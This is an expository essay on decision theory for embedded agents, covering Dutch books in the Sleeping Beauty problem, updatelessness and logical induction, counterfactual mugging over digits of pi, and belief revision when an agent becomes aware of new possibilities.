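A CDT halfer accepts the waking bet because it looks fair to her, with a few cents added in her favor. An EDT halfer refuses it. She reasons that if she accepts now and the coin landed tails, she accepts on both days, so the bet is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5. Briggs constructed a second Dutch book against EDT thirders. Its Sunday bet pays 15 on heads and costs 15 on tails, and its waking bet costs 20 on heads and pays 5 on tails. An EDT thirder counts the tails payoff twice, once for each day, so she values the waking bet at 1/3 × (−20) + 2/3 × 10 = 0 before the added cents. She accepts it and loses about 5 dollars however the coin lands.

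Briggs also proved that CDT thirders and EDT halfers are safe from every such set of bets if certain conditions hold. The agent must be certain that it bets the same way whenever it has the same information. Its accepting a bet must not be evidence about the matter it is betting on, and must bring it nothing except the stated payoff. Its beliefs about what the world is like, leaving aside its own place in it, must be coherent and change by conditionalization.

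EDT is vulnerable at the first assumption. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch book against sleeping beauties who are evidential decision theorists*, describes a variant in which Beauty's choice is also evidence about what she does at moments when her information is different but symmetrical. In this variant, an EDT agent can be certain to lose money whether it is a halfer or a thirder. Even when a decision theory paired with certain beliefs does well, its success is doubtful evidence that those beliefs are correct. Conitzer also urges caution on this point in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* The driver's case supports this caution, because two drivers who disagree about the probabilities can both carry out the best plan.

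### The general result

Avoiding a sure loss is a low standard, and Briggs's proof does not cover the driver, whose decision to continue at the first junction leads to another decision. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proved a stronger result in 2022, building on Piccione and Rubinstein. As Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues state it in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023), an EDT halfer could keep to any plan that is best in advance, and a CDT thirder could keep to any plan that an EDT halfer could.

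The result holds for any finite decision problem in which the agent knows the problem's structure, can randomize afresh at each decision, and faces nothing that responds to its choices except chance, fixed rules, itself and exact copies that share its payoffs. Tewolde and colleagues mention software that runs in many places at once but cannot pool its information, which is a more likely embedded agent than a forgetful driver.

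The driver shows why the CDT half of the result is true. If he continues with probability p at the other junction, a CDT thirder values continuing over leaving by

(4 − 6p) / (1 + p)

The numerator is the slope of 4p − 3p², the plan's value as judged from the bar, and the denominator is the number of junctions he expects to reach. He therefore wants to continue more often exactly when a slightly higher p would have made a better plan. The same relation holds in general. No small change improves the best plan, so a CDT thirder has no reason to depart from it.

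But a plan may be far from the best even when no small change would improve it. This can happen in the button game of the last section (10 dollars for two greens, 5 for two reds, nothing for a mixture) if the agent cannot tell the rounds apart. A CDT thirder that expects to press red in the other round does best to press red in this one, so it may be stuck with 5 dollars. It could also stay with a plan of pressing green with probability 1/3, because the two buttons then seem equally good to it. That plan earns 3.33 dollars on average, the worst of any available plan. An EDT halfer takes its choice to settle both rounds, so it presses green.

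If the agent can tell the rounds apart, it may press red twice, as UDT 1.0 may. This is because, under the definitions Tewolde and colleagues use, a choice is evidence only about choices made with the same information. For the driver, both sound pairings permit only the best plan. In general, both permit the best plan but may also permit worse ones, and an agent can be sure of following the best plan only if it chooses its whole policy at once, as UDT 1.1 does.

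Tewolde and colleagues show that finding the best plan is NP-hard even when every decision looks the same to the agent, which means that no efficient method for all cases is known. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) shows that it is NP-complete just to distinguish problems in which some plan reaches a given target from those in which every plan misses it by a small margin. Plans that a CDT thirder could keep to are easier to search for, because an algorithm can start from any plan and keep making small improvements.

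Whether the best advance plan is guaranteed to pass the test of Aumann, Hart and Perry also depends on what the agent can identify at each junction. The absent-minded driver cannot identify either one. Another driver might recognize the first junction but, at the second, be unsure which of the two it was. Board's *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver* shows that when ignorance is asymmetric in this way, the best advance plan may fail the test, and an agent with more information may do worse than one with less.

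### Predictors as copies

The result may also apply to Newcomb's problem, even though the predictor is not a copy of the agent. She might make her prediction by simulating the agent, and then the agent cannot tell whether it is the original or the simulation. Suppose it gives each a probability of one half. If it is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put a million dollars in the original's box, and if it is the original, taking one box costs it 1,000 dollars. One-boxing is then better by 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = 499,500 dollars, even for a CDT agent, provided it cares about what the original receives.

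*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) extends this idea to predictors whose responses can be reproduced exactly by sampling the agent's choice a fixed number of times and applying some rule to the results. Such a predictor can be treated as a set of simulations, and the best advance policy is again one that a CDT thirder could keep to, though, as before, it may not be the only one. In one of the paper's examples, a prisoner's dilemma between twins, a CDT thirder could settle on any of three policies, including the worst one available.

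For other predictors, they use a series of simulations that approximate the real response increasingly closely, or adjust the agent's beliefs about its location directly. All of these methods require the predictor's response to be continuous, meaning that a very small change in the agent's probabilities never makes the response jump. A predictor who fills the box only for agents that are certain to take only that box breaks this condition. Cooper and colleagues show that for some problems with such jumps, no reasonable rule for beliefs about one's location will always bring CDT into line with the best advance policy.

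## The digit of pi and whether to act on one's own calculations

The absent-minded driver forgets where he is, and the agent in counterfactual mugging learns how a coin landed, but both are assumed to know the result of every calculation already. A real embedded agent has to do its calculations, and the results change its probabilities just as observations do. Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* brings this into counterfactual mugging by replacing the coin with the parity of the trillionth digit of pi. With the same amounts as before, Omega asks for 10 dollars if the digit is odd. If it is even, Omega gives the agent 100 dollars, provided the agent would have paid had the digit been odd. To show that it isn't cheating, Omega can take the position of the digit from a random number that the agent chose before hearing of the game.

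An agent that hasn't calculated the digit gives odd and even a probability of one half each, so a policy of paying is worth 45 dollars, as before. Once it works out that the digit is odd, it has updated just by thinking, and paying is now worth −10 dollars.

In the new version, it is unclear what Omega is predicting when the digit is even, because an even digit of pi could not have been odd in the way that a coin that landed heads could have landed tails. Omega might run a copy of the agent and tamper with the copy's arithmetic so that the digit comes out odd. But a copy that calculates pi in several unrelated ways might notice the tampering, so the agent could adopt a policy of paying only when it notices tampering. It would then win the prize when the digit is even and keep its money when the digit is odd. Two agents with the same policy might also get different prizes because they do their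 arithmetic differently, which seems unfair.

The problem also works without tampering. Suppose Omega makes its prediction before anyone, Omega included, has the computing power to find the digit. It estimates the probability that the agent will pay if the digit turns out to be odd. Later, everyone can calculate the digit. If it is even, Omega pays the agent 100 dollars with the probability it estimated, and if it is odd, Omega asks the agent for 10 dollars. Nobody has to imagine false arithmetic, and judged from the earlier time, the agent still does best by being sure to pay.

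### Learning first and choosing afterwards

Soto describes a trade-off between learning and strategic advantage. Knowing the digit can help the agent choose better. But if the agent lets the digit affect its choices, it can no longer coordinate with the version of itself that would have existed if the digit had come out the other way. The same is true of anything else the agent could work out, from the tenth digit of pi to Fermat's last theorem.

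The trade-off would disappear if the agent knew where each piece of knowledge would matter. If the digit will come up only in Omega's game and in a television quiz, the agent can resolve to calculate it for the quiz and ignore it when it meets Omega. Usually, however, an agent can't list the situations it will face, or even the things it might work out. Scott Garrabrant, in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, says that poker is all about this trade-off and gives keeping secrets as another familiar case. Someone who behaves the same way whether or not she has a secret is better at keeping secrets, but this may hurt her socially when she has nothing to hide.

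Soto considers the suggestion that the agent could calculate everything and decide afterwards what to use, and replies that this decision must itself either depend on the digit or not. If it does, the agent will use its knowledge and refuse when it finds that the digit is odd, and Omega will have predicted this. If it does not, the agent is following a rule that it could have fixed before it calculated anything, which is what an updateless agent does.

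So the agent has to decide which choices may depend on which results before it knows those results, as Soto told Yudkowsky, and it may decide badly. An agent that is uncertain only about a coin can still reason perfectly about the game when it makes this decision, but one that is uncertain about mathematics has to decide after very little reasoning.

### A market in unproved sentences

The updateless agent needs probabilities for mathematical claims it hasn't checked. Dai's updateless theory left these to an unspecified "mathematical intuition", and ordinary probability theory does not supply them. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates why with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from anything, including 1 + 1 = 2. The probability axioms require a consequence to be at least as probable as what it follows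 from, so the agent must be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

Their alternative, logical induction, treats the agent's probabilities as prices in a market:

1. Each day, a slow theorem prover publishes a few more proved sentences.
2. Every sentence has a share that is worth one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The agent's probability for the sentence is the price at which it will both buy and sell that share. At a probability of 50 per cent, the price is 50 cents.
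3. Traders are programs that buy and sell shares at these prices. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) requires a trader's orders to vary continuously with the prices, so a trader can't switch abruptly from buying to selling at some exact price.
4. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses always stay above some fixed floor while its possible gains grow without limit. Gains and losses count as possible if they are consistent with what the theorem prover has published so far.
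5. The agent is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it. "Efficient" means roughly that the trader's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an algorithm can meet this standard. Each day, the algorithm pools the orders of a growing list of traders and limits what each can lose. It then searches for prices at which the pool can gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true. Such prices always exist because the orders vary continuously with the prices.

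Suppose the market kept charging 30 cents for shares in "the nth digit of pi is a 7" as n grew. One digit in ten seems to be a 7, so a trader that kept selling these shares would make about 20 cents on each. The price must therefore approach 10 cents if the market is to avoid exploitation, unless there is a quick way to predict the digits. If there is, some trader will use it, and the prices will reflect it, often long before the theorem prover reaches those digits. By the same reasoning, the price of "the nth digit is even" approaches 50 cents for digits that are too hard to calculate.

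Demski and colleagues compare this standard with the usual requirement that nobody can make a Dutch book against the agent. The requirement assumes that the bookmaker knows only what the agent knows, since anyone can lose to a bookmaker with better information. This assumption is hard to apply to mathematics, where what matters is how long it takes to draw a conclusion. Logical induction therefore requires only that the agent not be easy to exploit.

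### The first day's prices

A logical inductor gives an uncalculated digit a sensible probability, which seems to be what an updateless agent needs, but the criterion applies only in the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if someone rewrites its prices for any finite number of days, so the prices for the first thousand days can be almost anything. They also acknowledge that their guarantees take hold slowly, and that the algorithm wastes resources and is not designed to make decisions.

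This is bad for an agent that acts on its earliest beliefs. If q is its first price for "the digit is even", the policy of paying Omega is worth

100q − 10(1 − q) = 110q − 10

so the agent pays only if q is above 1/11. Suppose the first price happened to be five cents. The agent then refuses to pay, even if the price later rose to 50 cents and stayed there until the agent did the calculation. Going back to the state before the calculation was supposed to protect the agent's interests, but going back all the way leaves the decision to an accident.

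The same thing can happen with empirical beliefs. In *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, Abram Demski imagines an agent whose prior gives a probability of one half to being born in Lizard World, where lizards greatly reward anyone whose policy is to act on updated beliefs. If the reward is worth more than the mugging, an updateless agent on Earth refuses to pay Omega, and it keeps trying to please the lizards however long it lives on Earth. Demski points out that agents need broad priors to learn, and that broad priors contain many worlds like Lizard World.

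### Updating with a delay

The agent could instead think for a while before it becomes updateless. Demski worked out a version of this in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*. The agent runs a logical inductor for a short time and uses the resulting prices to choose a policy. It then runs the inductor for much longer, and the policy determines how the later prices affect its action. If the early stage is too short to find the digit of pi but long enough to price the claim about it near 50 cents, the agent chooses to pay.

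The method also handles a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has much more computing power than the predictor. Before choosing, the agent can work out exactly what the predictor did, and once it knows what is in the boxes, taking both seems best. Even a weak predictor can learn that such an agent usually takes both boxes, and will leave the opaque one empty. Under Demski's method, the agent chooses its policy at an early stage, which the predictor has enough computing power to reproduce. The agent can see at that stage that the predictor will respond to its policy, so it chooses to take one box.

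Demski nevertheless calls the method "just a dirty trick", because its success depends on how long the early stage lasts. If it is too short, the prices are still nonsense, and if it is too long, the agent already knows the digit. A shorter stage lets the agent pay in muggings that use easier digits, but it then has to take wilder possibilities seriously. Demski has no principle for choosing the length. One commenter says that an AI that updates too little may hand over control to beings that do not exist, while one that updates too much may miss chances to cooperate.

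The early stage can also move forward as the agent gets older, which Demski calls Eventual Learning in *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*. The agent is always updateless with respect to the beliefs it held at some earlier time, and that earlier time also advances without limit. In week 40, for example, it might act on its beliefs from week 20. It therefore takes account of every fact after a delay.

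Demski motivates this with a repeated mugging. Omega asks for money every week, explaining that it is still using the same coin toss and that if the coin had landed the other way, Omega would have paid out every week. The sums are the same each week, so if the agent's prior made it right to pay once, it is right to pay forever. Demski expects many readers to feel foolish paying by the hundredth week, and more so if the coin is a digit of pi. An agent with Eventual Learning pays for some time and then stops. If Omega instead tosses a new coin each week, the agent can keep paying if its delay is long enough, because the beliefs it acts on are always older than the latest toss.

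Demski has an imaginary Bayesian object that this agent is dynamically inconsistent. By its original prior, the agent loses an expected 45 dollars each week it refuses, so it would want to rewrite itself to keep paying. Demski answers that this is a reason to keep paying only if the prior deserves trust. In a textbook problem it does, because the coin is fair by stipulation, but a real agent's first prior has no such support. Demski doesn't claim that rationality requires Eventual Learning, and it remains unclear how long the delay should be.

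### Thoughts as observations

A more ambitious approach is to keep the agent fully updateless and improve its prior. Ideally, the agent would treat its thoughts like the demonstration tosses of the biased coin in Demski and colleagues, and act on a thought unless doing so would lower its prospects elsewhere. The possible observations are clear with coins, but thinking may shift all of an agent's beliefs a little, and no list of newly learned facts captures the change. Demski and colleagues therefore treat the agent's entire state of belief as the observation. A policy then assigns an action to every possible state of belief.

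This runs into a problem of size. On any given day, a logical inductor has prices for only finitely many sentences. A sentence that lists all of tomorrow's prices is far longer than any of them, so the agent has no sensible probability for it, and it can't average over the states of belief it might reach. Sam Eisenstat's unpublished solution, Bayesian logical induction, leaves the prices of short sentences almost unchanged and assigns new ones to these very long sentences. The new prices must satisfy

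P(φ today) = Σ P(tomorrow's price list is Q) × (the price of φ in Q)

where φ is any sentence and the sum runs over the possible price lists Q. If "the digit is even" costs 50 cents today and could cost either 90 or 10 cents tomorrow, the agent must consider the two equally likely. When tomorrow comes, it conditions on the list that actually appears. The market's shifts in price then count as ordinary conditionalization, and the agent has something to be updateless about.

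But the agent also satisfies the equation if it is certain that tomorrow's prices will be the same as today's. Any change would then have probability zero, which is no use for planning. Demski and colleagues conclude that the proposal needs further constraints. The agent also has to judge what would follow from adopting one response rather than another, and this too involves very long sentences. Soto suggests that an agent that believes a general claim should believe every instance of it, however long.

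Soto and Demski built an updateless theory on logical inductors in 2023, which Demski and colleagues now describe as "not a very good one". Soto drew the more general lesson that their framework could not settle which results the agent should update on, so this remained a free parameter. In an earlier attempt, *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors*, the agent was updateless about which set of axioms was true, but the digit of pi problem requires it to be updateless about what a calculation will yield.

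### UDT1.01

*UDT1.01* (Alex Appel, writing as Diffractor, 2024) begins with the question of what makes updateless choice so hard to compute. Suppose an agent makes one of two observations and takes one of two actions at each of ten steps. It can face 1,023 situations, so it has 2¹⁰²³ possible policies, a number with 308 digits. If the world can respond in any way to the whole policy, there is no shortcut to finding the best one, and no learning method can do well in every such world.

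Appel therefore considers a narrower class of worlds, where if the agent becomes slightly more likely to take some action in one situation, the probabilities of what it observes in other situations change in proportion. In the ten-step example, describing such a world takes about four million numbers. These numbers make up what Appel calls influence measures, which record how much the agent's behaviour in one situation affects what happens in another.

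The algorithm resembles UDT 1.0, which chooses one response at a time. It adds up the effects of a possible action, but judges different kinds of effect by the beliefs the agent held at different times:

| Effect of the action | Beliefs used to judge it |
|---|---|
| On the future | The agent's present beliefs |
| On the agent's past, through someone's prediction | Those of the past self that expected to be affected |
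| On how things would have gone if events had turned out differently | Those of the latest self that did not yet know how events would turn out |

The last row covers the mugging. When Omega asks for 10 dollars, the agent judges the cost by its present beliefs and the prize by the beliefs it held just before it worked out the digit. By then it may have been thinking for years and have a reasonable probability for "the digit is even", so the arbitrary beliefs it started with no longer matter. Appel's reason for not using even earlier beliefs is that an earlier self would have preferred to leave the decision to a better-informed later self, provided the later self could still make the same commitment.

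This preference for waiting is Good's theorem applied to thinking instead of observing. The argument assumes that committing to an act now has no special value, which is false if the agent faces an opponent that can see its present commitments but is too simple to predict its later choices. The algorithm includes a fourth term to correct for such cases.

All the terms except effects on the future depend on influence measures. If the agent's past selves believed that its choices have little influence through predictions, these terms will be small, and the agent will mostly behave like an ordinary updateful one. Other considerations can also outweigh these terms, so an agent that finds it can save the world by breaking a commitment may break it, even if its earlier self thought the commitment important enough to sacrifice a life for.

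According to Soto, Appel's unpublished results show that updateless policies can be fairly easy to compute and do well in the long run, assuming the environment contains little information that is harmful to learn. Learning theorists make a similar assumption when they suppose that exploring is safe. This assumption about the world may well be reasonable, but Demski concedes that nothing in reality rules out endless muggings on one coin or lizards. By December 2025, Appel had published five of ten planned posts, with the algorithm due in the eighth. In the published posts, Appel reports not yet being able to use a logical inductor as the agent's beliefs. The algorithm is also only meant to find policies that no small change would improve, so it could still press red twice in the button game.

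Appel is also the first author of *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, which does connect market-like beliefs to action. It proves an upper limit on how much an agent loses while learning. The agent's algorithm forms beliefs much as a logical inductor does, then balances using what it knows against exploring.

### Updating on calculations only

All this machinery is unnecessary if the agent should simply act on its calculations. A commenter on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* proposes that an agent should update on everything it works out but remain updateless about what it observes. It would pay Omega when the mugging depends on a coin flip, but not when it depends on a digit of pi that the agent has calculated. The commenter thinks such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly and can still cooperate in the Newcomb-like problems that are common in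 the real world. It would do badly if muggings over mathematics were common, but the commenter sees no reason to expect that. The commenter also finds it appealing to treat both kinds of uncertainty alike, but is "horrified by the mess" that results.

Soto's first objection is that no sharp line separates what an agent calculates from what it observes. He cites the philosopher W. V. Quine, who argued that no statement is true purely because of meaning or logic and immune to revision in light of experience. The commenter replies that the line is clear enough for a program with a prior over possible worlds and a fixed input channel, since it can count whatever it computes internally as calculation. Another commenter adds that unlimited computing power would settle every question of arithmetic but would never reveal how an unseen coin had landed.

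This rule works for a dualistic agent but is awkward for an embedded one. If the agent reads the digit of pi off a pocket calculator, it has observed the digit, so under the rule it should pay, but if it does the same calculation in its head, it should refuse. An agent that expected to be mugged would therefore prefer to have its arithmetic done outside its boundaries, which are not well defined for an embedded agent.

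Soto also doubts that other agents would follow the rule. If some of them gain a bargaining advantage by committing before they think, an agent that always thinks first may lose to them. He thinks mathematical muggings are unlikely in their original form, but that bargaining can have the same structure. The commenter asks for a realistic example in which being updateless about logic helps, and says the bargaining cases in the post seem to show that it leads to terrible decisions.

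The commenter suggests that an agent that sees a mathematical mugging coming can protect itself in other ways, such as building a second agent that will pay. Soto replies that the agent would have to decide to do this before it had thought much about anything, and so might commit itself to something foolish. The commenter doesn't dispute this, and accepts that an agent that updates on its calculations will sometimes miss out on money that an updateless agent would have won.

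## Commitments made before a possibility was thought of

An agent can overlook a possibility altogether and think of it only after making a commitment. This differs from not having worked out a digit of pi, where the agent knows what it is uncertain about. Suppose a woman finds a wet patch on her ceiling and gives 60 per cent to a leaking roof and 40 per cent to a burst pipe. She then realises that the bath upstairs may have overflowed, though she has no new evidence about the patch. Philosophers and economists call becoming aware of a new possibility in this way "awareness growth".

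Conditionalization can't tell her what to believe now, because it calculates new probabilities from old ones and she had none for the bath. She could treat the missing probability as zero, but then no evidence could ever raise it:

P(bath | E) = P(bath and E) / P(E) = 0 / P(E) = 0

Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021) point out in *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* that, for a standard Bayesian, a hypothesis added late stays at probability zero forever. Zero also misdescribes what the woman thought before, because she had no opinion about the bath either way. Someone who gives an event zero probability would happily bet her entire wealth against it, as Schipper (2025) notes in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*.

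### Keeping the old ratios

Conditionalization can only shrink the set of possibilities an agent considers. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, wanted a rule for cases in which the set grows. Columbus, for example, could allow for drowning, turning back or reaching India, but not for finding a new continent. Under their rule, a new possibility takes its probability from the old ones in proportion, so the ratios between the old ones stay the same. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) writes this as

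π₁(E) / π₁(F) = π₀(E) / π₀(F)

where E and F are events the agent had already considered, and π₀ and π₁ are its probabilities before and after its awareness grows. If the woman gives the bath 25 per cent, the rule gives these figures:

| | Roof | Pipe | Bath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60% | 40% | none |
| After | 45% | 30% | 25% |

The ratio between the probabilities of a roof leak and a pipe leak remains three to two. If she then finds that the bath is dry, conditionalization returns those probabilities to 60 and 40 percent, which is why Karni and Vierø call the rule reverse Bayesianism.

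She has good reason to lower the old figures. At 60 and 40 per cent, she would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the roof is leaking, and 40 cents for one worth a dollar if a pipe has burst. Together the tickets cost a dollar. She breaks even if either hypothesis is true and loses the dollar if the bath was the cause, so she can lose but never gain. Pettigrew uses bets like these in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?* to show that an agent may have to change its probabilities when it finds that its list of possibilities was incomplete.

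Reverse Bayesianism doesn't determine how much probability the bath should get, so it allows 5 per cent and 90 per cent equally. It also assumes that the old ratios are still reliable, though the agent formed them from an incomplete list. If the woman had never wondered what was above her ceiling, thinking of a bathroom there might also make a burst pipe more plausible relative to a leaking roof.

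Anna Mahtani's counterexample, which Pettigrew endorses, is about someone who hears singing in the shower at her friend Bob's flat. She thinks the singer is equally likely to be the landlord or Bob, who is a tenant, so she gives probability one half to "it is Bob" and one half to "it is a tenant". Then she realizes that Bob may share the flat with another tenant. If she must keep those two probabilities equal, she must give the other tenant zero. Karni and Vierø's version avoids this by applying only to the most specific possibilities on the agent's list, but Pettigrew has a counterexample to that too. Someone gives one third each to Jan being a liberal, a centrist or a conservative, then discovers that there are two kinds of liberal. With nothing else to go on, she might reasonably give one quarter to each of the four positions, which makes "liberal" twice as likely as "conservative".

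Schipper shows that even a little doubt about a prior can change the ratios. Suppose an agent is 90 per cent confident in one prior and 10 per cent confident in another, and always acts on the most likely one. When its awareness grows, the first prior may split into ten versions with 9 per cent each, while the second stays at 10 per cent, so the agent switches to the second. This would not happen to an agent that averaged over its priors, so the problem comes partly from acting on only the most likely prior.

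### Why the usual arguments disagree

Pettigrew examines what six arguments for conditionalization imply about awareness growth. The arguments come in three pairs, each with one argument about making good decisions and one about having accurate beliefs. All six support conditionalizing on new evidence, but they support three different rules for awareness growth.

One pair of arguments for conditionalization compares plans for updating and shows that an agent should expect, by its prior, that conditionalization will work best. The comparison requires the agent to know what it would learn in each possible world. But the agent can't list the ways its awareness might grow, because thinking of one would already make it aware of that possibility. Since it can't compare plans, these arguments don't constrain its new probabilities.

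Another pair, which goes back to David Lewis, requires the agent's prior to be a weighted average of the probabilities it might later adopt, because otherwise a bookmaker could guarantee it a loss. This requirement does apply to awareness growth, but it rules out almost nothing. The agent can respond to a new idea however strangely it likes, and the average will still equal its prior if it would have responded just as strangely, in the opposite direction, to some other idea that never occurred to it.

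The last pair lets the agent use its prior to choose a new one. New evidence gives the agent a reason to change its prior, because it stops caring about worlds that the evidence rules out. A new idea rules out no worlds, so the best choice according to the old prior is to keep every old probability exactly as it was. That is stricter than reverse Bayesianism and would forbid the change from thirds to quarters in Jan's case. If the new possibility lies outside all the old ones, as the bath does, the agent cannot use the prior to calculate an expectation, and again anything is allowed.

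The arguments conflict because they all rely on the prior, which covers evidence the agent might receive but not ideas it hasn't had. Pettigrew adds that a prior has authority only while it still reflects how the agent sees the world. A new idea often ends that authority for some beliefs, typically when the agent realizes it would have started with different probabilities if it had known of the possibility. Someone who discovers a new political category may rethink her beliefs about another person's politics, but she has no reason to rethink her estimate of the number of white rhinos.

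### The crazy predictor

An updateless agent keeps using its prior to choose when other agents would have updated on what they learned, so gaps in the prior matter more to it. In *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), Macé, Clifton and Kollin worry that commitment races will push AI systems to commit while there is still much they haven't thought of. Their example is a version of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. One driver, the predictor, foresees the policy of the other, Alice, and moves first. Alice gets 0 if she dares (drives straight on) and he swerves, −1 if she swerves and he dares, and −10 if they crash.

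At first Alice has thought only of a normal predictor, who swerves if he foresees that she will dare whatever he does. She therefore commits to daring and expects to get 0. Then the predictor dares. She had thought this impossible, and it makes her think of a predictor who dares whatever her policy is. Macé and colleagues call him crazy, though he may simply have unusual preferences or follow a principle of fairness that she hasn't thought of. If c is the prior probability that the predictor is crazy, her two serious options are worth

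EU(dare whatever he does) = −10c

EU(swerve if he dares) = −1

If she dares, her expected payoff is −10c, where c is the probability that the predictor is crazy, because she crashes only in that case. If she swerves, her payoff is −1, because either kind of predictor will dare if she is going to swerve. Daring is therefore better only if c is below 1/10.

An updateful Alice would swerve whatever the value of c, because the predictor has already dared. An open-minded Alice asks what c should have been when she made her commitment, had she known about crazy predictors. She then chooses the policy that does best under that prior, among those consistent with what she has already done. She uses the new idea but not the evidence that this predictor dared. If she decides that she should have considered the two types equally likely, daring had an expected value of −5, so she swerves.

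A normal predictor can take advantage of this. He foresees that she will swerve once she has thought of crazy predictors, so he dares in order to give her the idea. Macé and colleagues compare three kinds of updateless agent. A closed-minded agent ignores the new idea and keeps to its plan. An ex-ante optimal agent revises its prior and plan as Alice does. An unexploitable agent does the same, unless an adversary could gain by prompting the revision, in which case it keeps to a plan it found acceptable before. With c at one half, their results are:

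| | Normal predictor | Crazy predictor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-minded | 0 | −10 | −5 |
| Ex-ante optimal | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Unexploitable | 0 | −10 | −5 |

No policy in this game is both unexploitable and best by the revised prior. Macé and colleagues prefer the ex-ante optimal agent and accept that others will sometimes exploit it. Another problem is that a closed-minded agent may discover a rule that forbids the action its plan prescribes.

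### Paying for a hundred weeks

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) gives the example of Omega making weekly demands over a single coin toss. The agent does not think of any new possibility in that example, so Demski is extending open-mindedness to other reasons for changing a prior.

How long the agent pays under Eventual Learning depends on the delay. Suppose it always uses the beliefs it had at half its present age, and Omega first appears in week 100. The agent pays a hundred times before week 200, when it begins to use its beliefs from week 100. Those beliefs include how the coin landed, so it refuses from then on.

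Some readers see no reason ever to stop paying. One commenter compares the case to a single mugging in which Omega asks for a recurring payment, and another would be content to keep paying for fifty years. Demski concedes that the example communicates the intuition only to people who already have it, and thinks Lizard World, where lizards reward updateful behaviour, makes the point better. Demski doubts that other imaginary creatures punishing the same behaviour would cancel out every such reward.

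Demski also suggests treating the two outcomes of the toss as parties to a bargain. Suppose Omega will come five times, asking for 100 dollars each time against a prize of 10,000. The agent has 500 dollars and maximizes the product of its final wealth in the two worlds. If it pays k times, the product is

(500 − 100k) × (500 + 10,000k)

The product is 4.2 million for one payment, 6.15 million for two and 6.1 million for three, so the agent pays twice. But an ordinary updateless agent that valued money logarithmically would also pay twice, because maximizing the product is the same as maximizing the average logarithm, so the calculation doesn't show that the prior has to change. Demski also admits that the agent gains nothing from the deal in the world where it pays, so in that world it would have no reason to agree except as part of a larger bargain.

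A better argument for changing the prior is that agents don't fully know which prior they endorse. Suppose people want an AI to act updatelessly on their prior, but have only narrowed it down to two candidates. If the AI could find out which is right, and acting on a mixture of the two would be catastrophic, they would surely want it to find out and use the right one. Demski thinks people are in the same position themselves, because they are still working out which prior is correct.

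One commenter objects that some part of the environment might punish this kind of learning, and that nobody can separate safe updates from unsafe ones in general. The commenter would rather study the particular priors and environments that humans have. Demski is willing to assume that nothing punishes the agent for learning which prior it endorses. He proposes that the agent pay Omega a limited number of times, which captures some of the benefit of each approach. The commenter replies that the agent must still choose between the two approaches for any single demand.

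*Geometric UDT*, Demski's 2025 follow-up, turns the idea of bargaining into a definite rule. Suppose an agent thinks it equally likely that it ought to make rainbows, worth 100, or puppies, worth 90, and will soon find out which. If the value under each hypothesis depends only on what happens in the world where that hypothesis is true, an updateless agent plans to make whichever turns out to be right, for an expected value of 95. But if the value also includes what the agent would have done in the other world, making rainbows in both worlds is worth 0.5 × 200 = 100. Acting on what it learns is still worth 95, so the agent ignores what it finds out.

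Demski's rule guarantees each hypothesis at least the value it would get from an updateful agent, then maximizes the product of the gains above that level. This rules out making only rainbows, which would leave the puppy hypothesis with 0 instead of 90. A commenter objects that if both hypotheses give every world equal weight, the agent should just make rainbows, which take fewer resources. Demski answers that this would be a disaster if puppies are what matters. The rule breaks down when two hypotheses assign exactly opposite values to outcomes, because any gain for one is a loss for the other and the product can't rise above zero.

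### What the earlier prior should have been

Open-minded updatelessness works only if there is an answer to what the agent's prior should have been. Macé and colleagues mention dividing probability equally, favouring simple hypotheses, or asking what evolutionary processes would produce drivers who always dare, but they do not supply an answer. The choice can change what Alice does. If she divides her probability equally between normal and crazy predictors, she swerves. If she divides it equally among ten kinds of normal predictor and one crazy kind, the crazy kind gets a probability of 1/11, so she dares. Reverse Bayesianism can't settle the matter, because she had thought of only one type of predictor and has no old ratio between types to keep.

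Macé and colleagues would like agents to adopt better principles for setting priors as they discover them, but say it is unclear whether such principles exist for logical priors. If several priors are equally rational, as Pettigrew assumes, "the prior she should have had" may not determine a single policy. This doesn't matter when c falls on the same side of 1/10 under all of them.

A hypothesis invented late can also be made to fit everything that has already happened. Sterkenburg and de Heide found that this causes a problem for earlier methods of adding hypotheses to a Bayesian agent's list. An endless stream of false hypotheses, each tailored to past data, can prevent the agent from ever settling on the truth, even when the truth is on its list. In their solution, the agent treats a new hypothesis as having predicted the past as well as the agent did, so the hypothesis can gain an advantage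 only from later predictions. They prove that this restores a form of convergence to the truth.

### Steering what an agent thinks of

Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote the original post on commitment races, objected that open-mindedness lets the race start again. If agents revise their priors whenever someone does something they hadn't thought of, each has a reason to commit to strange threats so that the others will take those threats into account and give in. He granted that priors are probably harder to change this way than ordinary beliefs, since a threat the agent has already considered doesn't change its prior.

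A co-author replied that Alice is no worse off than if she had known about crazy predictors from the start. She would have wanted to swerve then too, and a normal predictor would have taken advantage of that. On this view, open-mindedness only gives others a reason to tell her things she would have wanted to know. Kokotajlo answered that the same could be said of anyone who gives in to threats, and that such a person is still exploitable.

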